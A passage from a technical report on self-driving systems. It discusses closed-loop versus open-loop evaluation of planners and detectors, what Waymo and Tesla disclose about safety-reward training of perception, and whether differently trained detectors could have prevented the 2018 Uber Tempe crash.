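Diffusion Planner did slightly better with each adapted detector than with the true objects. Its own mistakes evidently caused most of its failures, so better detection could not help much. The small advantage may be chance, because the 51-minute recording contains only about 190 separate 16-second stretches. With that few, a success rate near 57 percent has a standard error of at least three or four points.

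In this test, only the car's own movement could differ from the recording. Other road users followed their recorded paths, and the detectors apparently processed the original camera images, since the study describes no generated images for this part. If the simulated car drifted off the recorded route, its detections would still be based on images taken from the human driver's position. The test therefore ran the planner in closed loop, with the detector still in open loop. One adapted detector also runs on the researchers' real vehicle, but they report no driving results from it.

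In the same study, the researchers trained another planner, which works directly from camera images, with a reward that scored each planned path as a whole. Its open-loop score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but in closed loop its success rate fell from 84.4 to 78.1 percent and collisions rose from 7.8 to 12.2 percent. A car follows only about the first half-second of a plan before making a new one. This planner's paths began about 0.7 metres per second too fast, which hardly affected the reward, but the car repeated the error with every new plan.

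When the reward was instead based on the driving that resulted from repeated planning, the success rate was 94.4 percent and collisions fell to 2.6 percent. These closed-loop tests used generated images and only 90 short events. A reward for single plans could similarly fail to penalize a small but constant error in a detector.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which training signals can pass back from the planned path to the sensor inputs. Waymo also trains its driving system with reinforcement learning in simulation, but does not state whether the rewards change the part of the model that processes sensor data. The cars run smaller models that learn to imitate the large ones, so any effect on perception would reach the cars indirectly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous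 Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Tesla's April 2026 release notes for Full Self-Driving version 14.3, as reproduced by Electrek, list a better reinforcement learning stage and a better vision encoder as separate items. The copy published by Teslarati also mentions "rewards for better proactive safety" in training on small animals. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy as saying that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". These statements make it plausible that safety rewards change Tesla's perception layers, but none of them confirms it or gives test results.

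Searches up to December 2026 found no statement from either company that it trains a deployed perception component on safety outcomes. The searches did not cover other companies.

### Would different training have prevented the crashes?

Case reports are good evidence that the harm an error causes depends on the rest of the system, but much weaker evidence that a differently trained detector would have prevented a crash.

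Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). At that distance, even gentle braking would have prevented the collision. But Uber had changed many parts of the system, so the claim is not evidence about the effect of a different training loss.

Volvo also simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a change outside Uber's detector might have prevented the death.

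A direct test would run two detectors that differ only in their training loss on the car's recorded sensor data and pass their output to the same planner. The recording is no longer valid once a version brakes or steers differently from the real car, but the test could at least show when each would have reacted. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of these crashes.

Even that test would cover only a case that ended in a crash. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. To weight an error correctly in training, engineers would also need to know how often it had occurred on those drives without causing harm.
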